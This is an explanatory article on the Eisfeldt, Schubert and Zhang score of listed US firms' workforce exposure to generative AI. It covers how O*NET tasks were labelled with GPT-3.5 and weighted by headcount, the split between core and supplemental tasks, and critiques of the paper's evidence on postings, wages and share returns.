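# How Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang measure a firm's workforce exposure to generative AI

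## What the measure is for and what goes into it

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, made it widely known. By May 2023, three finance professors had developed a score from 0 to 1 for how much of a listed US company's work such software could speed up. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Taska and colleagues (2025) give IBM 0.488 and Starbucks 0.119, the highest and lowest scores in their ranking of large US companies.

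Economists use the term exposure for the weighted share of a firm's tasks that generative AI could speed up. A task counts in full if a tool like ChatGPT could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality, and at half weight if someone would first have to build extra software on top of the tool. The share is nearly half at IBM and about an eighth at Starbucks, where most staff make and serve drinks. Both companies are unusual, since Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, found a mean of 35% across 2,518 listed firms, with four in five firms between 27% and 44%.

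Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang built the score to study which listed companies gain value and which lose it when generative AI can suddenly do part of their employees' work. Share prices reflect investors' judgment of this, but they also move for many other reasons. To isolate the effect that comes through labor, a researcher needs to know beforehand which companies employ people whose work the software can do. The company-level data behind the score therefore cover only the jobs people hold, and exclude share prices, company statements about AI and the company's products.

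The measure leaves out products, which matters most for a company like Nvidia. Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) note in *Generative AI and Firm Values* that Nvidia's share price more than doubled in early 2023 because it supplies the chips for training generative AI models. This is product exposure, a stake in the technology through what a firm sells. Nvidia's workforce exposure is also high, at 0.468, but it would be the same if its employees kept their job titles and designed furniture instead.

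ChatGPT's release allows a clearer comparison of firms' market values before and after than earlier technologies do, because those spread slowly. ChatGPT had a million users after five days and 100 million after two months, so investors had reason to reassess many firms at the same time.

Andrea Eisfeldt holds a chair in finance at the UCLA Anderson School of Management and studies how financial markets relate to the wider economy, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). Gregor Schubert teaches finance at the same school, and UCLA Anderson Review's *Gregor Schubert* profile lists housing, urban and labor economics among his fields. Miao Ben Zhang, of the USC Marshall School of Business, had already done similar work on an older kind of automation. In an earlier paper, summarized on USC Marshall's *Cited* page, he measured how much of each firm's labor goes into routine tasks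 that machines could take over. Bledi Taska joined as a fourth author later in 2023, while working at Lightcast, a company that collects online job postings. By March 2024 he had moved to SkyHive, a workforce-software company.

### Why a high score can be good or bad news

A company with high exposure might need fewer people, because it would replace some labor with cheap software and lower its costs. Or it might keep everyone and get more out of them, since a worker with a better tool produces more in an hour. In 2023 Eisfeldt and colleagues described both possibilities and took no stand on which would prevail, or for whom. Both raise the cash a company can expect to earn, so the difference matters less to shareholders than to employees. Replacement lowers the demand for employees' labor and therefore their wages, while assistance may raise both.

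Competition is a risk for shareholders. If every firm in an industry can make the same saving, the existing firms may not get to keep it. A start-up that can put together a workable product with far fewer people than before, and has no old routines to change, may undercut an established company whose work is just as exposed. The established company's profits could then fall even though the industry as a whole had become more productive. Eisfeldt and colleagues saw a hint of this in real estate, where, contrary to the general pattern, the more exposed companies did worse on the stock market than the less exposed ones in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Fear of new entrants would explain that, but so might other things, and the price data alone are not enough to tell them apart.

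There are reasons to expect incumbents to keep much of the gain. The 2023 paper cites research finding that newcomers have had growing difficulty displacing established firms. A November 2023 version, *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2023), adds that an established company often owns data that make the technology more useful, such as years of exchanges with customers, which a start-up lacks. This second argument does not apply to exposed companies without such data.

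IBM provided an early case of replacement. On May 1, 2023, eight days before Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang posted their first draft, Bloomberg reported that the company would pause hiring for back-office jobs that AI could take over. The authors put the number of jobs at 7,800. The news was timely for their paper, which ranks IBM first among large companies. But it was one announcement by one company, and it doesn't show whether IBM's shareholders, customers or rivals would end up with the saving.

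The word "exposed" can mislead because it sounds like a warning. Schubert complained at a Federal Reserve conference in May 2026 that public discussion often distorts it. In the transcript, the Atlanta Fed's *Research Spotlight 2* (2026), he distinguishes exposure from adoption, which is whether people actually use the technology, and from economic value, which is what they gain or lose by it. He also multiplies each occupation's wage bill by the exposed share of its tasks and by the 50% improvement that defines exposure, which gives a total of about $1 trillion a year. He called such estimates very rough. The calculation assumes that every exposed task is done faster and that the time saved is worth what the worker earns in it, and neither can be established from the exposure score.

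Adoption can trail far behind exposure. In a later paper, *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert (2026) applies the occupation scores to the job postings of 87,032 US firms. The firms' average exposure in 2024 was about 34%, but fewer than 4% of them had mentioned generative AI in even one posting. Postings don't capture employees who quietly use chatbots, so actual use was surely wider, but the gap is still too large to ignore when reading an exposure score as a forecast.

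### Tasks, occupation codes and headcounts

Whole jobs are hard to score because software could help with some tasks much more than others. A food service manager reviews financial transactions, which software could speed up, but spends much of the rest of the day in or near a kitchen, where software could do much less. Eisfeldt and colleagues therefore judge each of an occupation's tasks separately. Labor economists had already used this approach to study computers and industrial robots.

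The tasks come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang use version 27.2, which has 19,265 task statements for 923 occupations. Practitioners or experts in each occupation write the statements, which are usually a single sentence. For example, one for telemarketers is about adjusting sales scripts to suit particular customers, and one for heating and air-conditioning mechanics is about connecting equipment to its fuel, water or refrigerant supply. The authors give an average of 22 statements per occupation, although these totals put it closer to 21.

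O\*NET describes each occupation once, for the whole country. A programmer at IBM and one at Walmart therefore have the same list of tasks and the same score, even if their actual work differs. Every difference between companies in the measure comes from the mix of occupations they employ.

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang link occupations to companies using the federal government's Standard Occupational Classification, which gives each occupation a six-digit code. The first two digits mark a broad group, such as 43 for office and administrative support or 41 for sales, which includes telemarketers (41-9041). O\*NET adds two digits to split some occupations more finely, but the data on companies' staff use only six, so the researchers average the finer categories together. That left 778 occupations in the 2023 paper, 678 of which also appear in the company data.

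Those data come from Revelio Labs, which uses job titles and employers listed on LinkedIn and other online profiles to count each company's employees by occupation. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang match the counts to Compustat, a standard database of listed companies' accounts. They use the counts for March 2022, the latest month they had. This date suits a study of ChatGPT's release because it came eight months earlier, before companies could have changed their staff in response. It is a drawback for measuring a company's exposure today.

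Online profiles also overrepresent some jobs, since a software engineer is more likely to keep one than a barista is. Unless the counts correct for this, they will overstate the share of head-office staff in a coffee chain's workforce, and therefore the chain's exposure. Starbucks would still score near the bottom, so the ranking of very different companies is probably reliable. The exact level of a score like 0.119 is less reliable, as are small differences between two retailers.

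The 2023 paper and the 2024 revision report scores for 2,518 firms, while the 2025 slides refer to 5,907. The smaller sample includes only firms for which Compustat also has basic company characteristics, which may account for part of the gap.

### What the authors borrowed

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang acknowledge taking much of their method from an earlier study. *GPTs are GPTs*, published in March 2023 by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock, examines how large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, might affect occupations in the United States. Eisfeldt and colleagues took from it the test of whether a task's time can be halved at equal quality, the categories for sorting tasks, the half weight for tasks that need extra software, and the use of a language model to do the sorting. They also followed it in combining task scores into occupation scores.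 Any fault in the time test therefore carries over into every company's score.

The new part is the link to companies through the Revelio counts. Occupations have no share prices or accounts, so researchers must match them to employers before they can study whether exposure makes a business more or less valuable. Zhang's work on routine labor had shown that one could characterize firms by the jobs inside them; the 2023 paper was, to its authors' knowledge, the first to do so for generative AI.

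### Versions and publication status

Several texts share the title *Generative AI and Firm Values*, but they differ in how they treat an occupation's tasks. The 2023 paper came out that May as Working Paper 31222 of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US organization that circulates economists' drafts. It treats all of an occupation's tasks alike and does not settle whether generative AI would replace workers or assist them.

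By November, Taska had joined Eisfeldt and colleagues, and they had data on job postings and wages. They now concluded that generative AI was, on balance, replacing labor more than assisting it. Part of their evidence was that wages in the most exposed third of occupations had fallen by 1.2% relative to all others since ChatGPT's release. That evidence covers a year at most, and early effects may not last.

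In March 2024, the authors added a split between core tasks, which are central to an occupation, and supplemental ones. They used it to identify which exposed jobs were more likely to disappear. One copy from that month is titled *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024), but the older title is now the usual one. In this revised paper, the occupation-level job postings run to August 2023 and the wage data to October 2023. The slides from spring 2025 extend the data on company profits to the third quarter of 2024.

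The basic method for calculating the total exposure score stayed much the same throughout, using the same O\*NET statements, the same OpenAI model to label them (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and the same headcounts from March 2022. So a company's score describes the technology of early 2023 applied to the staff it had a year earlier. Schubert told the Atlanta conference that estimates of this kind are "almost immediately out of date" because the models keep improving.

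No journal appears to have published the paper. The abstract on the NBER's page now mentions core and supplemental tasks, though the suggested citation there still names only Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang. IDEAS, an index of economics research, lists only the working paper. As recently as August 2026, Schubert cited it as a 2025 manuscript on SSRN, a site for research drafts. In the same reference list, he marked another article he wrote with Eisfeldt as forthcoming in a journal, so he would presumably have done the same for this one if it had been accepted.

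## Scoring the tasks and adding them up to a firm

Scoring a firm means labelling the tasks, averaging the labels within each occupation, and weighting the occupations by how many of the firm's staff work in each. The arithmetic is easy, and most possible errors are in the labelling or the staff counts.

### Labelling the tasks

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang used GPT-3.5 Turbo to sort the tasks at the end of March 2023. They sent the model one task statement at a time, with the occupation's title and a long set of instructions adapted from *GPTs are GPTs*. The instructions describe a language model that takes in and produces only text, handles up to 2,000 words of context, and has no facts from the past year unless the user supplies them. The user is a worker of average skill with a laptop. Quality counts as equal if a reviewer could not tell whether the worker had help from the model.

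The model then chooses one of four labels.

| Label | When it applies | Examples in the instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, direct exposure | A chat interface alone could cut the time by at least half | Translating, writing code, answering email | 1 |
| E2, indirect exposure | Only extra software built on the model could do so | Searching a company's own documents, looking up current facts | 0.5 |
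| E3, image exposure | The saving depends on tools that read or make images | Reading text from PDFs, editing pictures | 0 |
| E0, no exposure | None of these clearly halves the time | Manual work, precise measurement, in-person demonstrations | 0 |

The model is instructed to choose E0 in doubtful cases. E0 also covers hiring, grading and anything the law requires a human to do, so a zero does not always mean that the software cannot do the work.

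Each request includes two worked examples. An inspector's task of repairing faulty products is labeled E0, and a computer scientist's task of applying theory to create new technology is labeled E1. The second label is generous, since it is doubtful that a chatbot of early 2023 could halve the time it takes to invent something. Neither example illustrates E2, although E2 was more common than E1 in the results. The researchers shuffle the order of the examples for each task and set the model's temperature to 0 to minimize randomness in its choice of words.

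The model returns a label with a reason, the label again by itself, and a confidence level. Eisfeldt and colleagues do not use the confidence level, which was nearly always high. The reasons are more useful because a person can read them and spot labels based on a misunderstanding.

The researchers supply the list of what chatbots can do, and the model only matches tasks to it. In the revised paper, Eisfeldt and colleagues compare the model's role to that of a research assistant who sorts statements into categories that someone else has defined. The sorting requires knowledge of what a paralegal does, for example, but no insight into the model's own abilities. People could also do it, but the researchers estimate that they would need at least 200 hours, compared with less than two days for the model. An error in the list of capabilities would remain whether people or the model did the sorting.

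The model labelled 14% of the tasks (about 2,700) E1, 22% (about 4,200) E2 and 0.6% E3. Writing code for a website is E1 for web developers. Investigating the facts and law of a case is E2 for paralegals, because it requires searching current sources. Stitching wounds is E0 for physician assistants.

Dessaint (2025), in *Discussion of "Generative AI and Firm Values"*, suggests that the time test may pick out tasks in which software is more likely to replace a worker than to assist one. The test requires the same output in less time, which amounts to saving labor. A tool that let an analyst write a much better report in the same number of hours would not count. A study that uses the scores to find out whether AI replaces people may therefore be biased toward finding that it does. Dessaint concedes that there is no easy fix.

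### From tasks to occupations

An occupation's score is the weighted share of its tasks that are exposed:

occupation score = (N1 + 0.5 × N2) / (N0 + N1 + N2 + N3)

Here N1 is the number of the occupation's tasks labeled E1, and so on. Every task has the same weight, no matter how often workers do it.

The half weight for E2 is a convention rather than an estimate, but it strongly affects the level of the scores. The average task scores 0.25 with the half weight, but would score 0.14 if E2 tasks counted for nothing and 0.36 if they counted in full. The half weight can also hide differences between occupations. An occupation with four E1 tasks out of ten scores 0.4, and so does one with eight E2 tasks out of ten, although the second gains nothing until somebody builds the software. Eisfeldt and colleagues found similar results with other weights for E2. That is reassuring for comparisons between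 firms, but it does not show whether a firm's exposure is closer to 20% or to 50%.

Across the 678 occupations in the company data, the mean score is 0.23 and the median is 0.18. Telemarketers score 0.96, proofreaders 0.95 and computer programmers 0.85, while 17% of occupations, including stonemasons and surgical assistants, score zero. The average score is 0.40 for white-collar workers and 0.09 for blue-collar and service workers. Better-paid occupations tend to score higher, except for office support staff, who have fairly low wages and high exposure.

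Mathematicians have a surprisingly high score of 0.86, near the top. To defend it, Eisfeldt and colleagues cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had saved him much tedious work. But Tao also said it did not directly help with core tasks such as attacking an unsolved problem. His experience is consistent with a score that counts tedious tasks as much as core ones, but it is also a reason to interpret such a score carefully.

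### From occupations to firms

A firm's score is the average of its occupations' scores, weighted by the share of its employees in each:

firm score = sum over occupations of (share of staff × occupation score)

For example, a hypothetical company has two occupations. Occupation A has ten tasks, of which three are E1, two are E2 and five are E0, so its score is (3 + 0.5 × 2) / 10 = 0.4. Occupation B scores 0.1. If 60% of the staff work in A and 40% in B, the company scores 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28.

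Firms' scores have a mean of 0.354 and a standard deviation of only 0.078. They vary much less than occupations' scores, which have a standard deviation of 0.21, because nearly every company employs some people in high-scoring occupations and some in low-scoring ones. Microsoft and the manufacturer 3M both score 0.442, Alphabet 0.366, Apple 0.364, Amazon 0.317 and Walmart 0.235. Even with narrowly defined industries, Eisfeldt and colleagues attribute only 31% of the variation between firms to industry.

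Their list of the 100 largest US companies omits JPMorgan Chase, Visa and UnitedHealth, which were all big enough for it in November 2022. IBM therefore ranks first only among the large companies in the sample.

### Labels that contradict each other

In the 2023 paper, Eisfeldt and colleagues list ten randomly chosen tasks with the model's reasons for each score, and two of the scores are hard to reconcile. The model gave E1 to teachers of adult basic education meeting other professionals to discuss students' needs, on the grounds that it could help with emails about a student's progress. It gave E0 to agricultural engineers meeting clients to discuss their needs, because the task requires human interaction.

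This happens partly because a meeting fits two categories in the instructions. E1 includes informing "anyone of any information via any written or spoken medium", while E0 covers tasks that need a high degree of human interaction. Repeat runs of the model mostly agree, but they would not reveal this problem, because the model could make the same two choices every time.

Changing one doubtful label from E0 to E1 raises an occupation's score by about 0.05, because an occupation has about 21 tasks. If a tenth of a company's staff work in that occupation, the company's score rises by only 0.005. Scattered mistakes of this kind would largely cancel out across a workforce, but a consistent tendency to label office meetings more leniently than farm meetings would not. Ten examples are too few to tell which kind of error this is.

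### Who is missing from the staff counts

Comparing industries reveals a larger problem. In 2023, Eisfeldt and colleagues gave scores for whole industries, apparently weighted by national employment, since they include government, which has no listed companies. Their revised paper gives averages for the listed firms in each industry. Both sets use the same occupation scores, so they should differ only because the workforces do.

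| Industry | Whole industry | Listed firms |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Educational services | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Utilities | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Accommodation and food services | 0.11 | 0.35 (accommodation), 0.24 (food services) |
| Agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting | 0.086 | 0.39 |

Agriculture goes from last place to well above the average firm. One possible explanation is that few farm workers have online profiles, in which case Revelio's counts for these companies would consist mostly of office staff. Another is that publicly traded agricultural companies differ from ordinary farms. A seed producer, for instance, employs scientists and sales staff.

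The kind of company probably can't explain the whole gap. White-collar workers score 0.40 on average and everyone else 0.09, so a firm would need to be about 97% white-collar to reach 0.39. Office staff in these companies may be more exposed than average, which would lower that figure, but it would still be surprisingly high for a business that grows things. The result for textile mills is even stranger, because their listed firms average 0.42, level with data-processing companies at the top of the table, although the people who run textile winding machines score zero.

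Missing profiles would distort the invented company's score in the same way. If half the workers in occupation B had no profile, the counts would include 60 people in A for every 20 in B, and the score would rise from 0.28 to 0.325 with no change in the actual workforce.

Yet Starbucks scores 0.119, almost the same as its industry's 0.11, so the counts do not always miss low-paid service workers. Profile coverage also does not explain why professional services score lower among listed firms. Errors in assigning job titles to occupations might explain it, because random errors would pull every industry's score toward the middle, and the table shows roughly that pattern. One could test these explanations by comparing Revelio's counts with the employee numbers in companies' annual reports, some of which separate office staff from the rest. Until someone does, comparisons between similar companies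 are safer than comparisons between industries.

### Why the scores are stuck in early 2023

The instructions fairly described ChatGPT's capabilities when the researchers wrote them. As of late 2026, leading models can read whole books at once, work with images, search the web and carry out long computer tasks on their own. Much of what the instructions list under E2, such as looking up current facts or handling documents of more than 2,000 words, no longer needs extra software.

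If every E2 task became E1, the average task would score 0.36 instead of 0.25. Some tasks now labelled E0 would also move up, raising the average further, but manual work and decisions reserved for humans would stay E0 as long as the instructions exclude them.

The ranking of firms may have stayed more accurate than the scores themselves, since much of the progress in AI has been in the desk work that already scored high. Companies that depend on visual work are a likely exception. The video-game maker Activision Blizzard scores 0.295, below Exxon Mobil at 0.320, possibly because image tasks and the detailed review of visuals both count as zero.

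### Other weights and other task lists

Weighting occupations by headcount treats a senior engineer and a receptionist alike, although the company pays them very different amounts. In *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, Agyekum (2026) proposes weighting each occupation by its share of the firm's payroll from 2019 to 2021. If people in occupation A earn twice as much as those in B, the invented company again scores 0.325 instead of 0.28. Payroll weights would usually raise a firm's score, because better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed. They suit a study of cost savings, but headcounts are better for studying how many workers the technology may affect.

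Agyekum plans to take the payroll figures from Canadian government records, which would also avoid relying on online profiles. So far he has run the method only on data for 20,000 made-up firms, so nobody yet knows how much the two kinds of weight differ in practice.

The task list can also be changed. O\*NET updates an occupation only about every five years, and employers can rewrite a job much faster. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, therefore took tasks from 9.4 million US job postings published between January 2021 and June 2025. They used one language-model step to extract the tasks from each posting and another to apply much the same time test, so two postings for the same occupation can have different scores.

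Average exposure in the postings rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. Wang and colleagues attribute 52% of the decline from the third quarter of 2023 onward to a shift in hiring toward less exposed jobs, and 39% to changes in the tasks of comparable jobs. A fixed occupation score can capture the shift in hiring if the staff counts are recent, but it misses the changes in tasks. But postings describe the people a company wants to hire rather than those it already has, and employers may reword an advertisement without changing the job. Exposure was also changing before ChatGPT existed, so AI cannot have caused all of the change.

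The closest comparison is *Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms*, in which Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues (2025) combined their own occupation scores from *GPTs are GPTs* with Revelio's staff counts for 7,894 listed firms. The average firm had 17% of its tasks exposed to a language model alone, 47% when E2 tasks count half, and 77% when they count fully. The 47% corresponds to Eisfeldt and colleagues' 35%, but is a third higher even though both teams used the same definitions and the same supplier of staff data.

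Part of the gap may come from the different sets of firms, but E2 is the more likely source. If direct exposure were also 17% in the smaller sample, a mean of 0.354 would imply that about 37% of tasks there are E2, compared with 60% in the larger sample. A task qualifies as E2 if it is "easy to imagine" software that would halve the time it takes, and labellers can reasonably disagree about what is easy to imagine. Labaschin and colleagues also found that exposure differs more between these categories than between firms within one category, so the treatment of E2 can affect the level of a score more than the choice of firm does.

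### The downloadable scores

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang have posted their occupation and firm scores online in Stata and CSV formats. Each file has four columns: an identifier, the total score, the part from core tasks and the part from supplemental tasks. The firm file identifies companies by their Compustat code, so users need a way to match codes to names.

The notes to the file describe its occupation codes as codes from the 2010 edition of the federal classification, but the tables in the paper use the 2018 edition, which gives some occupations, such as computer programmers, a different number. Anyone who merges the scores with other data should check which edition the file uses. Neither file separates E1 from E2, so a user trying a weight other than one half has to label the tasks again, using the prompt in the paper's appendix.

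## Separating core tasks from supplemental tasks

An occupation's exposure score doesn't show whether software will replace its workers or assist them. Earlier automation studies often measured how easily computers could replace an occupation by its share of routine tasks. In the revised paper, Eisfeldt and colleagues argue that this approach confuses replacing a task with replacing a job, and that it also matters which tasks the software can do.

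### The proofreader and the architect

Some of an occupation's tasks matter more to employers than others. For proofreaders, correcting or recording errors and omissions is a core task. If software can do it more cheaply, proofreaders lose their advantage in the main thing employers pay them for, so demand for them should fall, and later their wages. Eisfeldt and colleagues, following the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, note that instead of abolishing the job, a firm could repackage the remaining tasks into a new one for people without the scarce skill the core task required.

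For architects, preparing maintenance manuals and reports is a supplemental task, while representing clients who are seeking bids or awarding construction contracts is a core one. An architect who spends less time on manuals can serve more clients, which makes architects more valuable to employers. But if clients already have all the architectural work they want, firms will need fewer architects when each one works faster, as Eisfeldt and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

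They therefore predict that, of two equally exposed occupations, the one with more of its exposure in core tasks will have lower demand and wages after ChatGPT's release.

The prediction about proofreaders may be right, but it doesn't follow from the exposure labels alone. A task can pass the time test even if software can't do it without the worker. A proofreader who checks twice as many pages an hour is better at the core task, and if cheaper proofreading attracted enough new business, employers might want more proofreaders. So the condition about unmet demand matters for core tasks too.

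### O\*NET's rule and the ShareSupp formula

Eisfeldt and colleagues use O\*NET's division of tasks into core and supplemental. According to O\*NET's *Scales, Ratings, and Standardized Scores*, a task is core if at least 67% of the workers who rate it call it relevant to their job and its average importance rating is at least 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5. All other tasks are supplemental.

Supplemental tasks are more varied than the architect example suggests. They include tasks that most workers do but consider minor, and tasks that fewer than 67% call relevant, however important they are to those who do them. A task that 60% of an occupation's workers specialized in and rated 5 for importance would still be supplemental. Software that halved the time it takes could threaten the specialists' jobs rather than free them from a chore. O\*NET's *Task Ratings* also cover how often workers do each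 task, but frequency doesn't affect the classification.

ShareSupp is the share of an occupation's exposure that comes from supplemental tasks:

occupation ShareSupp = sum of the supplemental tasks' scores / sum of all tasks' scores

The invented occupation A has three E1 tasks and two E2 tasks, so its task scores add up to 4. If one of the E1 tasks is supplemental and the other exposed tasks are core, its ShareSupp is 1/4 = 0.25. For a firm, the formula weights each occupation by how much exposure it contributes:

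firm ShareSupp = sum over occupations of (share of staff × occupation score × occupation ShareSupp) / firm score

If occupation B has a ShareSupp of 0.5, the invented firm's ShareSupp is (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5) / 0.28, or about 0.29. This is close to A's value of 0.25 because A accounts for most of the firm's exposure. Readers can calculate the same ratio from Schubert's posted files by dividing the supplemental column by the total.

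In an average occupation, 24% of tasks are supplemental. Among occupations with any exposure, supplemental tasks account for an average of 23% of that exposure, so supplemental tasks are about as exposed as core tasks, according to the labels. This share, ShareSupp, varies widely across exposed occupations. It is 0.14 or less in half of them and 0.67 or more in a tenth. Like total exposure, it varies much less across firms, and four in five firms fall between 0.13 and 0.29.

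The ratio is unreliable for occupations with little exposure. An occupation with 21 tasks and a score of 0.05 has only about one point of exposure, which might be a single E1 task. Its ShareSupp would then be either 0 or 1, and changing that task's importance rating from 3.0 to 2.9 could switch it from one to the other.

### Job postings and wages after ChatGPT

To test the prediction, Eisfeldt and colleagues used Lightcast's data to count monthly US job postings for each occupation from January 2022 to August 2023. They compared how postings changed after ChatGPT's release in more and less exposed occupations, adjusting for each occupation's usual number of postings and for monthly changes in overall hiring. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation (0.209) was associated with about 8% fewer postings.

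The coefficient behind that figure is −0.387. When they added ShareSupp to the regression, the coefficient was −0.672 for an occupation with only core exposure, or about 14% fewer postings per standard deviation, and +0.387 for one with only supplemental exposure, or about 8% more. The positive result comes from a separate column of their table, but Dessaint points out that this column is the same regression written another way, so it is not additional evidence.

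The estimates −0.387 and −0.672 are also not quite comparable, because ShareSupp is undefined for occupations with no exposure, so the second regression omits them. Judging by the numbers of observations, the first regression covers 777 occupations and the second 646. Omitting the unexposed occupations may account for some of the difference between the estimates, but it cannot explain the contrast between core and supplemental exposure within the second regression, which is too large to be a likely result of chance.

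To study wages, Eisfeldt and colleagues used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, from January 2022 to October 2023, and adjusted for workers' age, education, experience, gender and race. An increase of one standard deviation in total exposure was associated with wages about 0.5% lower, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The decline was 1.4% for core exposure alone, while supplemental exposure alone was associated with a 1.8% rise. Separating core from supplemental tasks therefore changes the wage results much more than the postings results. The wage data also cover only people with a recorded hourly wage, so they probably omit many salaried professionals.

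Eisfeldt and colleagues also tested whole firms, counting each listed firm's postings for the most exposed third of occupations. Firms with one standard deviation more exposure (0.078) cut these postings by 11%, and the estimate for firms with only core exposure is about 24%. Employment in these jobs fell much less, by 0.6% and 3.2% respectively. That is plausible, since a company can stop advertising a job long before the people who hold it leave.

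### Where the effects change direction

The regressions also imply a level of ShareSupp at which more exposure has no effect. The last column below shows this level, calculated by dividing the first coefficient by the second and ignoring the signs. This column is not in the paper.

| Outcome | Coefficient if all exposure is core | Change if all exposure is supplemental instead | ShareSupp at which the effect is zero |
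|---|---|---|---|
| Postings, by occupation | −0.672 | +1.059 | 0.63 |
| Postings, by occupation within a firm | −1.014 | +1.749 | 0.58 |
| Hourly wages | −0.065 | +0.152 | 0.43 |
| Firms' postings for highly exposed jobs | −3.038 | +8.100 | 0.38 |
| Firms' staff in highly exposed jobs | −0.414 | +1.500 | 0.28 |
| Share returns after ChatGPT's release | +0.380 | −1.937 | 0.20 |
| Forecast earnings per share, 2023 | +2.563 | −4.892 | 0.52 |
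| Forecast long-term earnings growth | +21.077 | −87.229 | 0.24 |
| Gross profit | +6.087 | −24.678 | 0.25 |

For postings, the effect becomes positive only above 0.63, close to the 90th percentile of exposed occupations, so more exposure goes with fewer postings in nearly nine out of ten of them. Few occupations have mostly supplemental exposure, but Eisfeldt and colleagues name financial managers and pharmacy aides as examples.

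The result for share returns is harder to reconcile with their account. The estimated effect of exposure on returns is zero at a ShareSupp of about 0.20, and the median firm is at 0.19. The estimates therefore imply that exposure had almost no effect on the typical firm's share price in the two weeks after the release, and lowered it for firms with a higher ShareSupp.

Dessaint raised a version of this problem as a discussant. If supplemental exposure makes workers more productive, it should raise a firm's value, but the coefficients imply a large loss for a firm with only supplemental exposure. He found this "not easy to understand". No ordinary firm comes close to having only supplemental exposure, so the size of the loss is an extrapolation. But the turning point of 0.20 is in the middle of the actual range, so the puzzle also applies to ordinary firms.

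Eisfeldt and colleagues interpret the returns as evidence that investors expected savings from replacing labor. The positive coefficient on core exposure fits that interpretation, but the negative coefficient on supplemental exposure does not, because help with minor tasks should at worst be worth nothing to shareholders. Even if employees received the gain as higher pay, shareholders would lose only if pay rose by more than the extra output was worth. ShareSupp may instead reflect another characteristic of the firms, such as their industry, which this regression does not control for. If so, that characteristic could also explain some of the apparent benefit of core exposure.

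The regression also weights firms by market value, so Apple, worth about $2.1 trillion at the time, counts almost 40 times as much as the mining company Freeport-McMoRan. The median ShareSupp of 0.19 counts every firm once. If the largest companies have unusually low ShareSupp, exposure could have raised the value of most of the stock market, measured in dollars, without raising the value of the typical firm. That would help explain why the average coefficient, without the split, is clearly positive at 0.216. For this to be the full explanation, the largest companies would have to be very different from other firms, because the split regression gives 0.216 at a ShareSupp of about 0.08, and nine in ten firms are above 0.13. This comparison is rough, since the average coefficient also depends on how exposure and ShareSupp vary together. Schubert's firm file has the figures needed to check.

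Paul Whelan, who discussed the paper at a Hong Kong conference in 2025, advised Eisfeldt and colleagues to look directly at analysts' forecasts instead of noisy share returns. The forecasts fit the replacement reading better than returns do. At the median firm's ShareSupp, exposure still goes with higher forecasts for earnings and growth, and with higher actual profits. But above a ShareSupp of about 0.25, which more than a tenth of firms exceed, exposure goes with lower growth forecasts and lower profits.

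### The fall in technology hiring

Technology companies employ many people in exposed occupations, and some were shrinking in 2023 for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. This alone could have reduced postings for exposed jobs. Eisfeldt and colleagues therefore compare occupations within the same listed firm in the same month. A company that cut all its hiring equally would not affect this comparison. The coefficient is −0.657 overall and −1.014 with only core exposure, both larger in magnitude than in the national data.

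This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but a company that hired too many programmers in 2021 would still later cut programming jobs more than its other jobs. Web developers are one of the paper's examples of core exposure, so a slump in software jobs could look like an effect of core exposure even within firms. The firm-level tests do not help, because they count only postings for highly exposed jobs and would also pick up a general hiring freeze.

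Timing is another problem. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) argues that the decline began before the release. Wang and colleagues also find, in their analysis of postings, that average exposure fell from early 2022. Eisfeldt and colleagues have only 11 months of data up to the release, so a decline already under way could look like an effect of the release. They don't chart postings month by month or repeat the test without computer occupations, though either would help to tell the two apart.

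### Important tasks and expert tasks

Even if the timing is right, importance may be the wrong way to divide tasks. Eisfeldt and colleagues support their argument with a phrase from a 2024 lecture by the MIT economist David Autor, *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (Autor and Thompson, 2024): "not just how many tasks but which tasks". Autor was distinguishing tasks by the expertise they require. The lecture compares crossing guards, who earn a median of $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn $137,380. Preventing collisions is essential to both jobs, but far fewer people know how to do it with aircraft.

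Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect of automation depends on whether the remaining tasks require more or less expertise than the job did before. In lecture slides from MIT (2026), Autor considers an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks. If the lost tasks were the expert ones, more people can do the job, so employment rises while wages stay flat or fall. If they were the inexpert ones, wages rise while employment stays flat or falls. According to an MIT summary, past automation had these effects.

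Thompson gave MIT Sloan the example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets used to set them apart. Satellite navigation made that knowledge unnecessary, which lowered wages but led to many more drivers. Finding the way is surely a core task for a taxi driver, so by the proofreader argument, the number of drivers should have fallen.

Eisfeldt and colleagues found that job postings and wages both fell with core exposure, which fits their prediction better than the taxi pattern. But their data end within a year of ChatGPT's release, while Autor and Thompson study changes between 1980 and 2018. The taxi pattern could still emerge later, because newcomers need time to enter an occupation that has become easier. Postings also do not measure how many people work in an occupation.

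O\*NET's task ratings do not include the level of skill a task requires, so they cannot show which division is better. O\*NET does rate level for general skills. Speaking is important for both lawyers and paralegals, for example, but lawyers need a higher level of it. A researcher who wanted to separate expert from inexpert tasks would have to estimate expertise another way, as Autor and Thompson did from the language of the task descriptions.

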